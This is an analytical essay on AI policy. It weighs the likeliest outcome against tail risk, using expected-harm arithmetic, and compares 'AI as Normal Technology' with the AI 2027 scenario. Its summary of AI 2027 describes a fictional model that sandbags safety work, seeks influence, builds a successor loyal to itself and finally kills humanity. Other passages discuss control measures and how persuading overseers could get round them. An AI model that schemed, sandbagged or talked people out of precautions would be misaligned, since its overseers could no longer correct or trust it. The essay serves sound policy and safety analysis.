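# Planning for AI's likely course when most expected harm may lie in unlikely scenarios

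## Why the likeliest outcome and the expected harm can favour different policies

Policy on artificial intelligence (AI) depends on forecasts, and those forecasts differ. Some researchers expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, while firms, laws and habits adjust along the way. The best-known statement of this view is "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. It forecasts the median outcome. Other researchers expect a far more abrupt change, with AI systems overtaking human abilities before institutions can respond.

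Most of the argument between them concerns which future is more likely. But a critic can accept that slow, manageable change is the most probable course and still think it wrong to plan around it, because a less probable future could be so much worse that most of the expected harm lies there. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the web forum LessWrong, comes close to this argument. It grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably more right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but says the real question is whether AI might change human life more than any earlier technology. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, likewise calls AI predictable in its median effects and possibly catastrophic in its extremes, and wants governments to plan for both.

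This objection is more modest than the one Narayanan and Kapoor usually meet. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the fullest published reply to them, disputes their median forecast: it expects AI to start rapidly improving itself within two to ten years. Someone who agrees doesn't need an argument about improbable futures. The argument examined here is for people who put the chance of this at, say, one in twenty.

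### Median, mean and tail

Suppose a forecaster lists the possible outcomes of AI in order of harm and gives each a probability. The median outcome has half the probability on worse outcomes and half on better ones. The mean, or expected harm, is the sum of each outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. The tail here is the improbable, extremely harmful end of the range.

In a symmetrical distribution the median and the mean are equal, so it does not matter which one a planner uses. Harm from a powerful technology is unlikely to be distributed symmetrically. Most outcomes may involve moderate damage, while a few are hundreds or thousands of times worse. If a forecaster decides that the worst outcomes are ten times worse than she had thought, the mean rises but the median does not change.

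The expected (mean) harm can be far higher than the median even in a smooth distribution such as the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the harm follows a bell curve. The mean of a log-normal is exp(σ²/2) times its median, where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the harm. With σ = 1 the mean is about 1.6 times the median, with σ = 2 it is 7.4 times, and with σ = 3 it is 90 times. The median is therefore a worse guide to the expected harm when a forecaster knows less about the scale of the harm.

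### What a fast takeoff would be

The improbable future that critics usually have in mind is a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman within months or a few years, too quickly for institutions to adapt. Writers define the term in several ways, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank RAND that language models drafted under human direction, compares two of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls minutes to days fast, months to years moderate, and decades to centuries slow. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth, and calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A rise that took eighteen months would be fast in the sense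 used here, moderate for Bostrom, and possibly slow for Christiano, so a probability for "fast takeoff" is hard to interpret unless the forecaster gives her definition.

The proposed mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, this loop accelerates only if a proportional improvement in AI software brings a more than proportional improvement in the research that software goes on to produce. For example, progress speeds up if 10% better software yields 12% more research output, but slows down if it yields 8% more.

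Nobody knows which side of that line the technology will fall on. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* points out that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and that AI systems running as many parallel copies could add the equivalent of millions more. It suggests this could compress years of progress into months or less, but calls the evidence preliminary. Sarma and colleagues describe an opposing school of thought, which holds that hardware, data and diminishing returns would leave a decade or more between fully automated research and superintelligence. The objection requires only that the acceleration has some modest probability and would be very bad, so it doesn't depend on settling this dispute.

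### Two worlds

A small example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. The harm could be measured in deaths, money or anything else that can be added up.

Suppose there are only two possible futures. In the gradual world, which has a probability of 95%, AI does 10 units of harm. In the takeoff world, which has a probability of 5%, it does 1,000. The median outcome is the gradual world, with a harm of 10. The expected harm is

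0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 9.5 + 50 = 59.5.

The takeoff world contributes 50 of the 59.5 units, so a planner who considers only the most likely future ignores 84% of the expected harm.

More generally, let *p* be the probability of the takeoff world, *H* the harm in it and *h* the harm in the gradual world. The takeoff world holds the larger share of the expected harm when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*h*, which is to say when

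*H*/*h* > (1 − *p*)/*p*.

At a probability of 5% the right-hand side is 19, so a takeoff has to be more than 19 times as harmful as gradual change to contribute more expected harm. In the example it is 100 times as harmful. At a probability of 1% the threshold rises to 99, and the takeoff still contributes slightly more expected harm (10 units against 9.9). At 0.5% it contributes less (5 units against 9.95).

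The result also depends on the harm in the gradual world, which gets less attention. If that harm is 60 instead of 10, the gradual world has 57 units of expected harm and the takeoff world has 50. Someone who thinks that ordinary, slow AI will do serious damage, for instance by entrenching inequality or wrecking democratic institutions, can accept the 5% chance of takeoff and its harm of 1,000 and still conclude that most of the expected harm lies in the likely future.

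Central bankers have reasoned in this way for decades. In the autumn of 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt, the US Federal Reserve cut interest rates although its officials thought the American economy was growing well and would probably continue to do so. In *Risk and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2004), Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman at the time, explained the cut as insurance. He and his colleagues feared a small chance that the default would severely disrupt financial markets. Even allowing for its low probability, they judged this a worse threat than the somewhat higher inflation that a cut might cause in the more probable case. He argued that a central bank has to consider the spread of outcomes around the most likely path as well as the path itself.

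The precedent illustrates the form of the argument well but gives weaker support for applying it to AI. The Fed had a well-tested tool and had seen financial panics before. Its precaution also had little downside, since Greenspan and his colleagues had reasons, such as rising productivity, to worry little about inflation that year. Greenspan added that policymakers can quantify only a limited number of risks with any confidence.

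### A share of the harm is not a share of the effort

The choice between policies should depend on how much expected harm each one removes, and a policy may remove very little of a very large harm. So the fact that 84% of the expected harm lies in the takeoff world doesn't mean that 84% of the effort should go there.

Suppose a government can adopt only one of two policies. Policy A addresses the gradual world and cuts the harm there by 20%. Policy B addresses the takeoff world, where useful work is harder to do. Which policy is better depends on how well B works and what other effects it has.

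| Policy | Effect | Fall in expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | Cuts gradual-world harm by 20% | 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 |
| B, weak version | Cuts takeoff harm by 2% | 0.05 × 20 = 1.0 |
| B, stronger version | Cuts takeoff harm by 5% | 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 |
| B, stronger version with a side effect | Cuts takeoff harm by 5% and raises gradual-world harm by 10% | 2.5 − 0.95 = 1.55 |

Policy A reduces expected harm more than the weak version of B, although A does nothing about 84% of that harm. If B cuts takeoff harm by 5%, B is better, but if it also makes the gradual world 10% worse, A is better again. To match A, B must cut takeoff harm by 3.8% without the side effect and 5.7% with it. It is hard to imagine anyone measuring a policy's effect on an unprecedented event that precisely.

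The side effect is the realistic part of the example. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defences against one kind of AI future can make the other worse. They reason that concentrating control over AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence but would worsen the ordinary abuses of a concentrated industry.

Because the takeoff scenario accounts for 84% of the expected harm, removing 1% of the harm in that scenario prevents 0.5 units of expected harm, while removing 1% of the harm in the gradual scenario prevents 0.095. A policy aimed at takeoff can therefore remove about a fifth as large a percentage of the harm in its scenario and still prevent as much expected harm as a policy aimed at gradual change. Whether this advantage is enough to favour the takeoff policy depends on how much each policy can reduce the harm in its scenario.

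Policies may also change the probability of a takeoff, and small changes matter a lot. Lowering it from 5% to 4% would cut the expected harm by 9.9 units, five times what policy A achieves, and raising it to 6% would add the same amount. A measure that looks harmless in the gradual world could do most of its damage by making a takeoff more likely.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, applies the same distinction to when AI systems will fully automate AI research. It separates a scenario's probability from its "leverage", meaning how much good a given effort would do if that scenario happened. Its authors think an AI takeover is more likely if full automation arrives by 2027 than if it arrives by 2035. They don't conclude that everyone should work on the earlier date, because leverage also depends on who is acting.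 Researchers who can start at once may well achieve more in the 2027 scenario, while funders, who need years to spend large sums well, probably achieve more in the later one.

### The premises of the objection

Set out in full, the case against planning around the median outcome needs five premises.

1. The framework under criticism describes only the likely case. If Narayanan and Kapoor's advice already covers the takeoff world, the objection misses them. They say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the core of their thesis is a causal account of how AI and society interact, and not any particular impact, which makes it less obvious that a median forecast is all they offer. Their essay is the place to check.

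2. Most of the expected harm lies outside the likely case. This is the condition on *H*/*h*, and it can fail if slow change is harmful enough. Two rival scenarios put it to the test: AI 2027, which describes a takeoff within a few years, and gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence little by little without any takeoff.

3. The probability of the tail is credible. In the two-world example a tenfold error, from 5% to 0.5%, reverses the answer, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that estimates of AI risk often differ by more than that and lack any sound basis. The AI Futures Project answers that deep uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if one were certain of safety. Both points seem right, and together they leave the planner without a number. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes a way to get one, with some people writing detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and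 insurance underwriters putting probabilities and losses on them, though it concedes that deep ambiguity would remain. A forecasting tournament on human extinction shows how far apart careful estimates can stay.

4. Expected harm should guide the choice. A person can accept every number above and reject the rule, most often because it seems to let a minute chance of a vast harm outweigh everything else. Economists' calculations about climate change and AI show what the rule recommends when the probabilities are small but not absurdly so. Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment about a stranger who makes an incredible promise, shows what happens when they are absurd.

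5. Something useful can be done about the tail at an acceptable cost. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2004) illustrated robust policy with a person who carries an umbrella every day, whatever the forecast. That is sensible because umbrellas are light. Sarma and colleagues warn that talk of catastrophic tails can justify almost any amount of precaution, while the costs (research never started, small firms driven out by the expense of compliance) are diffuse and easy to overlook. The responses to asteroid 2024 YR4, swine flu and COVID-19 show what acting on an uncertain warning has cost, and what waiting has cost. The disputes over licensing AI developers and over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, raise the harder case, where protection against one future may do damage in the other.

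## Narayanan and Kapoor's essay: a framework for the median outcome

Narayanan is a professor at Princeton University, and Kapoor is a doctoral candidate there. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they present "AI is normal technology" as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. The objection concerns their prescription and takes the prediction as given.

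### From a new method to a changed society

Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow change because they separate four things that people often lump together as "AI progress". Invention yields a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns a method into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of that use through society, which may require firms to reorganise and legislatures to change the law. In his slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives examples from programming. The language model is the method, a code editor that uses it is the product, and the early adopters are individuals who make simple apps with it.

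Each stage is slowed by different factors. For methods, these include the cost of computing and the herd behaviour of researchers, who neglected neural networks for decades and have now relied on a single design, the transformer, for most of the last ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely heavily on these limits in their argument. They accept that AI systems might one day speed up progress in AI methods without limit, though they think it more likely that the automation of AI research will increase gradually.

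Turning a method into a dependable product takes longer, because mistakes in the real world can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, needed only a few hours of play against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in harder conditions and the extra driving supplies better data. That loop took over two decades, because the cars had to avoid crashes while they collected the data. Much of the knowledge a product requires is also tacit, meaning that employees have it but it isn't written down anywhere for an AI system to read.

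People then have to change their habits. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it rarely, so it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. These numbers are old, but they still show why Narayanan and Kapoor want to count hours of use rather than people with access.

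Diffusion is the slowest stage. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, until their owners redesigned whole buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Caution slows diffusion further where errors can kill. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a hospital software company, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

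### Control without a breakthrough in alignment

Slow change could still end with AI out of human control. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep control without breakthroughs in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims that their developers or users intend. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's environment. In their view, a capable system endangers people only if it gains power. They would rather prevent it from doing so, whereas researchers who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a sufficiently capable system will gain power whatever anyone does, and so try to make sure that it would use that power well.

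Most of their methods come from older branches of engineering. Operators can limit a program to the files and tools its task requires, a practice known in computer security as least privilege. They can install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety threshold, audit it before deployment, monitor it afterwards and make its actions reversible. Simpler and more reliable AI systems can supervise more capable ones.

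Narayanan and Kapoor also expect ordinary commercial caution to filter out dangerous systems. If a robot told to "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible" stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with an important decision. A system that behaves well in tests and badly once it has power is a harder case. They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but they regard deception as an engineering problem in which defenders have an advantage because they can inspect the system's internals. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

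Their confidence depends partly on their prediction that AI systems won't be much more capable than people who have AI to help them. In 2025 they proposed testing this on two tasks, predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Persuasion matters more here because people operate most of the controls. A system that could reliably talk its overseers out of a precaution could get around limits it couldn't break by technical means, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that control is easier if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded. Scott Alexander, who wrote the AI Futures Project's reply to them, thinks there is no reason to expect evolution to have brought human ability at such tasks anywhere near the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human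 ability comes from tools, including AI, and not from biology.

### What the forecast leaves out

Narayanan and Kapoor say they aim to describe "the median outcome" but have not tried to quantify probabilities. So they use "median" loosely, and readers can't tell whether they give a fast takeoff a 10% or a 0.1% chance. Instead, they offer predictions whose outcomes would show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology.

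Narayanan and Kapoor also decline to describe what might come after a world in which AI is far more advanced than today but people still control it. They write that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial society would be like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. Because they reject fast takeoff, they expect people to be better able to prepare for the next stage once this one has arrived.

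If change is slow, waiting does little harm. In a fast takeoff, people would lose the chance to prepare during the months they had meant to use for it. Narayanan and Kapoor's decision to look no further is therefore reasonable only if the probability of a fast takeoff is negligible, or if nobody could usefully prepare for one now. A forecast of the median outcome can't establish either condition.

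The essay also leaves out military AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis than they could give it. That is a fair limit for an essay, but an estimate of expected harm can't leave out the uses of AI whose purpose is to do harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor do, however, allow for catastrophe in their advice to governments. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan calls existential threats a valid thing to worry about and says he is glad that people are researching them. The essay's policy proposals are for governments that don't know which future they face, and most of them, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, should help in either. The objection is weak against these proposals but stronger against a smaller group, including the release of open models,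 which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "cautiously" while conceding that they might make a superintelligent system harder to control.

Some sympathetic readers attribute a stronger view to Narayanan and Kapoor. Paul Ohm, a law professor who reviewed their work in June 2026 for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, reads them as saying that any preparation for superintelligence today would aim at the wrong targets. When he quotes their passage about waiting, he replaces "the scenario we describe in Part II" with a bracketed phrase about AI models achieving superintelligence. This change implies that they would wait for superintelligence before preparing for it, when they would actually begin earlier, once AI is highly advanced but still under human control. Their position is easier to defend than the one he gives them, though it still assumes that there will be enough time to prepare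 between that point and superintelligence.

### What if AI methods improve very fast?

Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", because benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it. The argument therefore doesn't depend on AI research progressing gradually.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) restates Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis that a long causal chain separates a gain in capability from its effect on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. They write that many of the limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems", so a system can't escape them by improving its own design. For example, an AI system that rewrote itself overnight might propose a thousand new drugs by morning, but people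 would still have to run clinical trials, which take years. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion therefore doesn't depend on whether recursive self-improvement occurs, although Alexander's does.

The objection therefore has to aim at the external limits. Let *q* be the probability that AI research accelerates sharply, and *r* the probability that the external limits then fail to contain the result. The probability of the takeoff world is roughly

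*p* = *q* × *r*,

leaving aside any failure of the limits without an acceleration. A forecaster who puts *q* at 30% and *r* at one in six arrives at 5%, the figure in the two-world example. Another forecaster could put *q* at 60%, and so be far more impressed by the technology, yet trust the external limits enough to put *r* at 1%. Her *p* is 0.6%. With the harms in that example, the takeoff world then contributes 6 units of expected harm and the gradual world 9.94. News of faster AI research bears mainly on *q*, whereas most of what Narayanan and Kapoor argue is about *r*.

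How low *r* could reasonably be depends partly on the historical evidence for the limits. That evidence is good, but nearly all of it concerns technologies that had to spread through hospitals, factories and offices before they had large effects. An AI company can use a new system in its own research without waiting for those institutions to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor could correctly reply that the system still acts only through the access the company gives it, but then safety depends on the company's caution rather than on society's slow adoption of technology.

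The words "and should be" also matter because Narayanan and Kapoor are both describing existing limits and urging people to keep them. They say in the guide that their thesis is as much a prescription as a prediction, and that human and political choices could bring about radically different futures, including the one in AI 2027. A government that relied on the prediction but ignored the prescription would raise *r*.

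### Wrong wholesale

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, advise against looking for a middle position between the essay and AI 2027, which many readers have tried to do. They argue that each side has a coherent account of how technology affects society, and that someone who mixes the two may contradict herself. They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be "wrong wholesale than slightly wrong".

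This is perhaps the most important sentence in the guide for a planner. Governments can usually live with small errors in a forecast. If AI takes twenty years to spread instead of thirty, retraining schemes start late and officials catch up. A wholesale error would mean that several assumptions failed at once, so that AI spread quickly, control proved hard and institutions reacted too slowly. Policies that depended on those assumptions would fail together. The possible outcomes then form two clusters, as in the two-world example, and a planner learns almost nothing about one cluster from a median that lies in the other.

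The remark rules out a comfortable reply to the objection, that the truth will probably lie close to the median and advice suited to the median will need only small corrections. It doesn't specify the probability of being "wrong wholesale", which could be 1% or 40%. Nor would such an error have to mean disaster, since superintelligent AI might arrive quickly and do mostly good.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement. This is consistent with their claim that self-improvement is not a crux, because an event can make a theory less probable without refuting it. Self-improvement is therefore worth watching for even on their view.

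They now plan to do so. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They still hold that human and organisational change will set the pace, but one of the lab's aims is to measure progress towards self-improvement and give early warning of its effects. In the first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had produced, and the lab will repeat the exercise with newer models. If the whole takeoff took only a few months, the warning might come with little time left to act on it.

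The thesis itself has not changed much. In *At a glance*, a list of their work that runs to August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor say they are expanding the original essay into their next book. In 2025 they planned to finish the book in late 2026 and publish it in 2027.

### Who makes the objection

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepts half of the framework. He calls the essay one of the best and wisest pieces he has seen about AI, and he finds the economic evidence consistent with it. Three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising for radiologists, whom many people had expected AI to replace. But Thompson also asks what happens if the essay is wrong.

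Thompson is much less reassuring about safety. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, he points to cyberattacks and biological threats, and argues that AI is abnormal because it develops dangerous abilities that even its developers don't foresee. He concludes that governments may have to stop companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree about the remedy, but they concede that attackers don't have to wait while organisations slowly adopt AI. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers.

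Thompson doesn't quite make the argument from expected harm. He cites a forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that gives a 60% chance of self-improving AI by 2028, and someone who believes that isn't worrying about an improbable future. For Narayanan and Kapoor, the forecast would still be only a value for *q*. Thompson's split verdict matters for another reason. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so a reader can coherently accept one set without the other. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that they would probably be wrong wholesale. If the two sets are largely independent, they could be right about jobs and wrong about control. This would be bad for a planner, because years of steady employment figures would seem to confirm the framework until control failed.

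People state the objection explicitly less often than one might expect. At least one person replying to the essay online does, arguing that the impact of an AI catastrophe would be large enough to make up for its low probability. Makrehchi's advice to governments amounts to the same argument.

LawAI, a research organisation that studies law and AI, reaches a similar conclusion by arguing for what it calls optionality, which means preparing government to act across a broad range of scenarios. Its argument assumes only that there is a "real possibility" of AI bringing about a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution within ten years, that the form of this transition is deeply uncertain, and that the technology would need some government oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this. They also compare AI to the Industrial Revolution, although they expect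 the change to take decades.

Ohm sides with Narayanan and Kapoor. He thinks the phrase "normal technology" rightly puts the burden of proof on people who say that the coming decades will be unlike anything in the history of technology. This seems right as a rule for deciding what to believe, but it is a poor rule for deciding what to insure against, since homeowners buy fire insurance without proof that their houses will burn. They buy it because the premium is small compared with the loss, however, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that some AI policies would have very large drawbacks.

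### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject the calculation

Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this line of argument. In the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute they describe expected-utility policymaking, in which an official applies the arithmetic of expected harm to benefits as well and chooses the policy with the highest total. They give these reasons for rejecting it:

- Forecasters of AI risk have neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model to work from.
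- The effects of policies are also uncertain, and in direction as well as size. A restriction meant to prevent a catastrophe might make one more likely.
- The value of an outcome depends on moral views that people don't share. Some regard extinction as almost infinitely bad because it would prevent all future lives, and calculations that involve infinities tend to lead to absurd conclusions.
- A liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and nobody knows how to enter a breach of that principle as a cost.

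Narayanan and Kapoor want to replace the calculation with policies that people with very different values can accept, and that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them were false.

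## AI 2027 and gradual disempowerment: where does the expected harm lie?

The two-world example assumed that a fast takeoff is improbable and would do far more harm than gradual change. Serious researchers dispute both assumptions. AI 2027 treats superintelligent AI as more likely than not to arrive within ten years, so in its view a takeoff isn't an unlikely scenario. Other researchers think that people could lose control of their future without any takeoff, in which case much of the expected harm lies in the slow world.

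### From automated coding to loss of control

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Lifland is a highly ranked forecaster. *AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

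OpenBrain uses its AI systems mainly to speed up its own research. AI 2027 expresses this speedup as a multiplier on algorithmic progress, meaning the discovery of better ways to turn computing power into capable AI. With a multiplier of 1.5, the company makes as much of this progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

| Date in the story | Stage | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
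| Early 2026 | Agent-1 assists human researchers | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches the best human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 automates coding | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most human researchers no longer contribute anything useful | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | 50 |

By December 2027 OpenBrain has a superintelligence, which the authors define as a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

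AI 2027 includes bottlenecks in these numbers. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at thirty times normal speed. Algorithmic progress becomes only four times faster, because research needs more than code. In June algorithmic progress is ten times faster, but AI progress as a whole is only about five times faster, because roughly half of it normally comes from extra computing power, which still grows at its usual rate.

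In AI 2027, OpenBrain loses control of Agent-4 because of how it trains the model. The training rewards success at hard tasks, and outside a few areas where graders can check the answers, it rewards answers that merely look honest as much as honest ones. Agent-4 develops drives to do research and gain influence, and treats the company's rules as an obstacle. Researchers notice that Agent-4 does better at some safety work when they add random noise to the model, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage that work. The evidence is worrying but inconclusive, and DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the system.

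AI 2027 has two endings. In the one written first, which follows what seemed most plausible to its authors, Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 and not to the company, OpenBrain. Officials find its advice so good that they give the successor more and more authority during 2028 and 2029. In 2030 a later system, designed jointly by the American and Chinese AIs, kills humanity with biological weapons. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control.

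The commercial caution that Narayanan and Kapoor count on fails in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain's leaders see the warning signs and carry on, because they are more afraid of losing to China. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion doesn't rule out the story's ending either. *AI 2027* says the ending would still make sense if the AI had only the political skill of a typical corporate lobbyist. Officials in the story give up power mainly because the AI is useful and nothing has gone wrong so far.

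### Why the authors don't treat takeoff as a tail

The title of AI 2027 has misled some readers about its forecast. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that their medians were later. At publication the medians were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Lifland and Larsen. In forecasts like this, the mode often falls before the median, because the technology could arrive decades after the modal year but only a few years before it.

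AI 2027 is also uncertain about how long the takeoff would last. In its story, AI goes from a competent research engineer to a system better than people at everything in about a year. It calls this pace roughly a median guess and says the takeoff could plausibly be five times faster or slower, which would mean about five years at the slow end. Governments could do a good deal in five years that they couldn't do in one, so even someone who accepts the forecast should expect less harm in some versions of it than in others.

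Any particular ending is less likely than the takeoff that leads to it. If a forecaster gives a takeoff a 60% chance, and thinks there is a one in ten chance that control then fails, the probability of a harmful takeoff is 6%. The harm she is worried about is then still a tail risk, even though she thinks a takeoff is likely.

A reader who trusts neither camp completely may get there too. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the authors of AI 2027 have the right account of AI, and that on their account a harmful takeoff has a probability of 60%. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, she puts it at 1%. Her overall probability is

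0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.069,

or about 7%. This isn't the middle position that Narayanan and Kapoor warn against, because she has left each account as it is and divided her confidence between them. Six of her seven percentage points come from the account that she thinks is probably wrong, so her answer depends almost entirely on how much weight she gives to people she disagrees with. No calculation can tell her what that weight should be.

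### Can AI research speed itself up?

Alexander, in his reply for the AI Futures Project, calls self-improvement the main point of disagreement and complains that Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as a sideshow. They do give it only a few paragraphs. They point out that the number of AI papers has been doubling in under two years, but doubt that progress has been equally fast. A study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more. If that holds for AI, a large increase in machine-written research might entrench current methods.

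Alexander agrees with them that AI research will be automated gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins. His group's model has no sudden jumps, and he points out that an exponential curve is also continuous. He compares it to Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is close in height to the points beside it. The two sides disagree about how steep the curve is, and calling the change "gradual" doesn't settle that.

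How steep it is depends partly on how much experience an AI system needs in order to learn. Alexander responds to Narayanan and Kapoor's example of self-driving cars by arguing that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so learning to drive can't inherently take decades. In his view, self-driving cars took so long because current AI learns inefficiently, and he sees no reason why future systems couldn't learn more efficiently than people.

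One reader of his reply, who has taught people to ride motorcycles, thought the comparison unfair because learners make counterintuitive movements correctly without being taught. This suggests that they rely on evolved abilities and aren't learning from scratch. That weakens Alexander's example, though an AI system can also start with extensive earlier training. His argument works best for skills that a system could practise in simulation or learn from existing records. It works less well when the process being studied is itself slow, such as an economic policy that takes years to show whether it has succeeded.

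The outcome also depends on how much room for improvement remains. *AI 2027* accepts that research has diminishing returns. Suppose that people working alone would exhaust the possible improvements in AI methods after ten years. With a multiplier of 100, AI would reach the same limit in 36.5 days, but the resulting system would be no better than the one people would have built after ten years. If the limit is low, then even with a high multiplier the takeoff would end early and produce a very good research tool rather than a superintelligence.

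Alexander also thinks a company with a superintelligence could use it to remove the external limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. He assumes the superintelligence would be built before it met those limits. Narayanan and Kapoor think the limits would prevent a company from building one, because an AI system can't become that capable without a long period of feedback from real use.

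The main question seems to be whether a company can get from today's systems to superintelligence using only its own computers and staff. If it can, slow adoption by hospitals and factories offers little protection. If it can't, the external limits apply throughout the process, and the people in charge of them have years to react. It would help to know whether companies can teach AI systems to run an organisation or judge a research programme without first having them do it in the real world. Evidence about the economy as a whole won't settle the question.

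### Where the two camps agree

In July 2025, members of both camps attended a two-day workshop and looked for strong disagreements about the near term. To their surprise, they found none. That November they published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Nicholas Carlini had brought them together and written the first draft.

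Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen that AI will remain a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate with each other at least as well as the best people, and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would have failed or lost its use if a company developed and deployed such systems within ten years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree, though "only barely", that strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029 and that the world at the start of that year will probably look much as it did in 2025. When they wrote this, their median forecasts had moved later, to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen.

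Both camps thought that AI systems might match or beat experts on most existing tests of AI ability by 2027 or 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't take that as a sign that AI could do the experts' jobs, because they think the tests are poor measures of real work. AI 2027 gives more weight to some of the tests, especially those that involve AI research. Both camps could therefore see the high scores they expected and still disagree.

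AI 2027 and "Gradual Disempowerment" predict nearly the same events until late in the decade, so a planner who hopes to wait and see which is right would have trouble telling them apart before then.

The statement also brings the two sides closer on safety. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI systems will continue to be misaligned on the current path, often in ways that tests fail to detect. They conclude that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. Kapoor and colleagues all oppose giving current AI control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres, and agree that rapid, secret improvement in AI capabilities would be dangerous. The two sides disagree about what happens later. AI 2027 predicts that every other form of control will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, unless someone solves alignment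 first.

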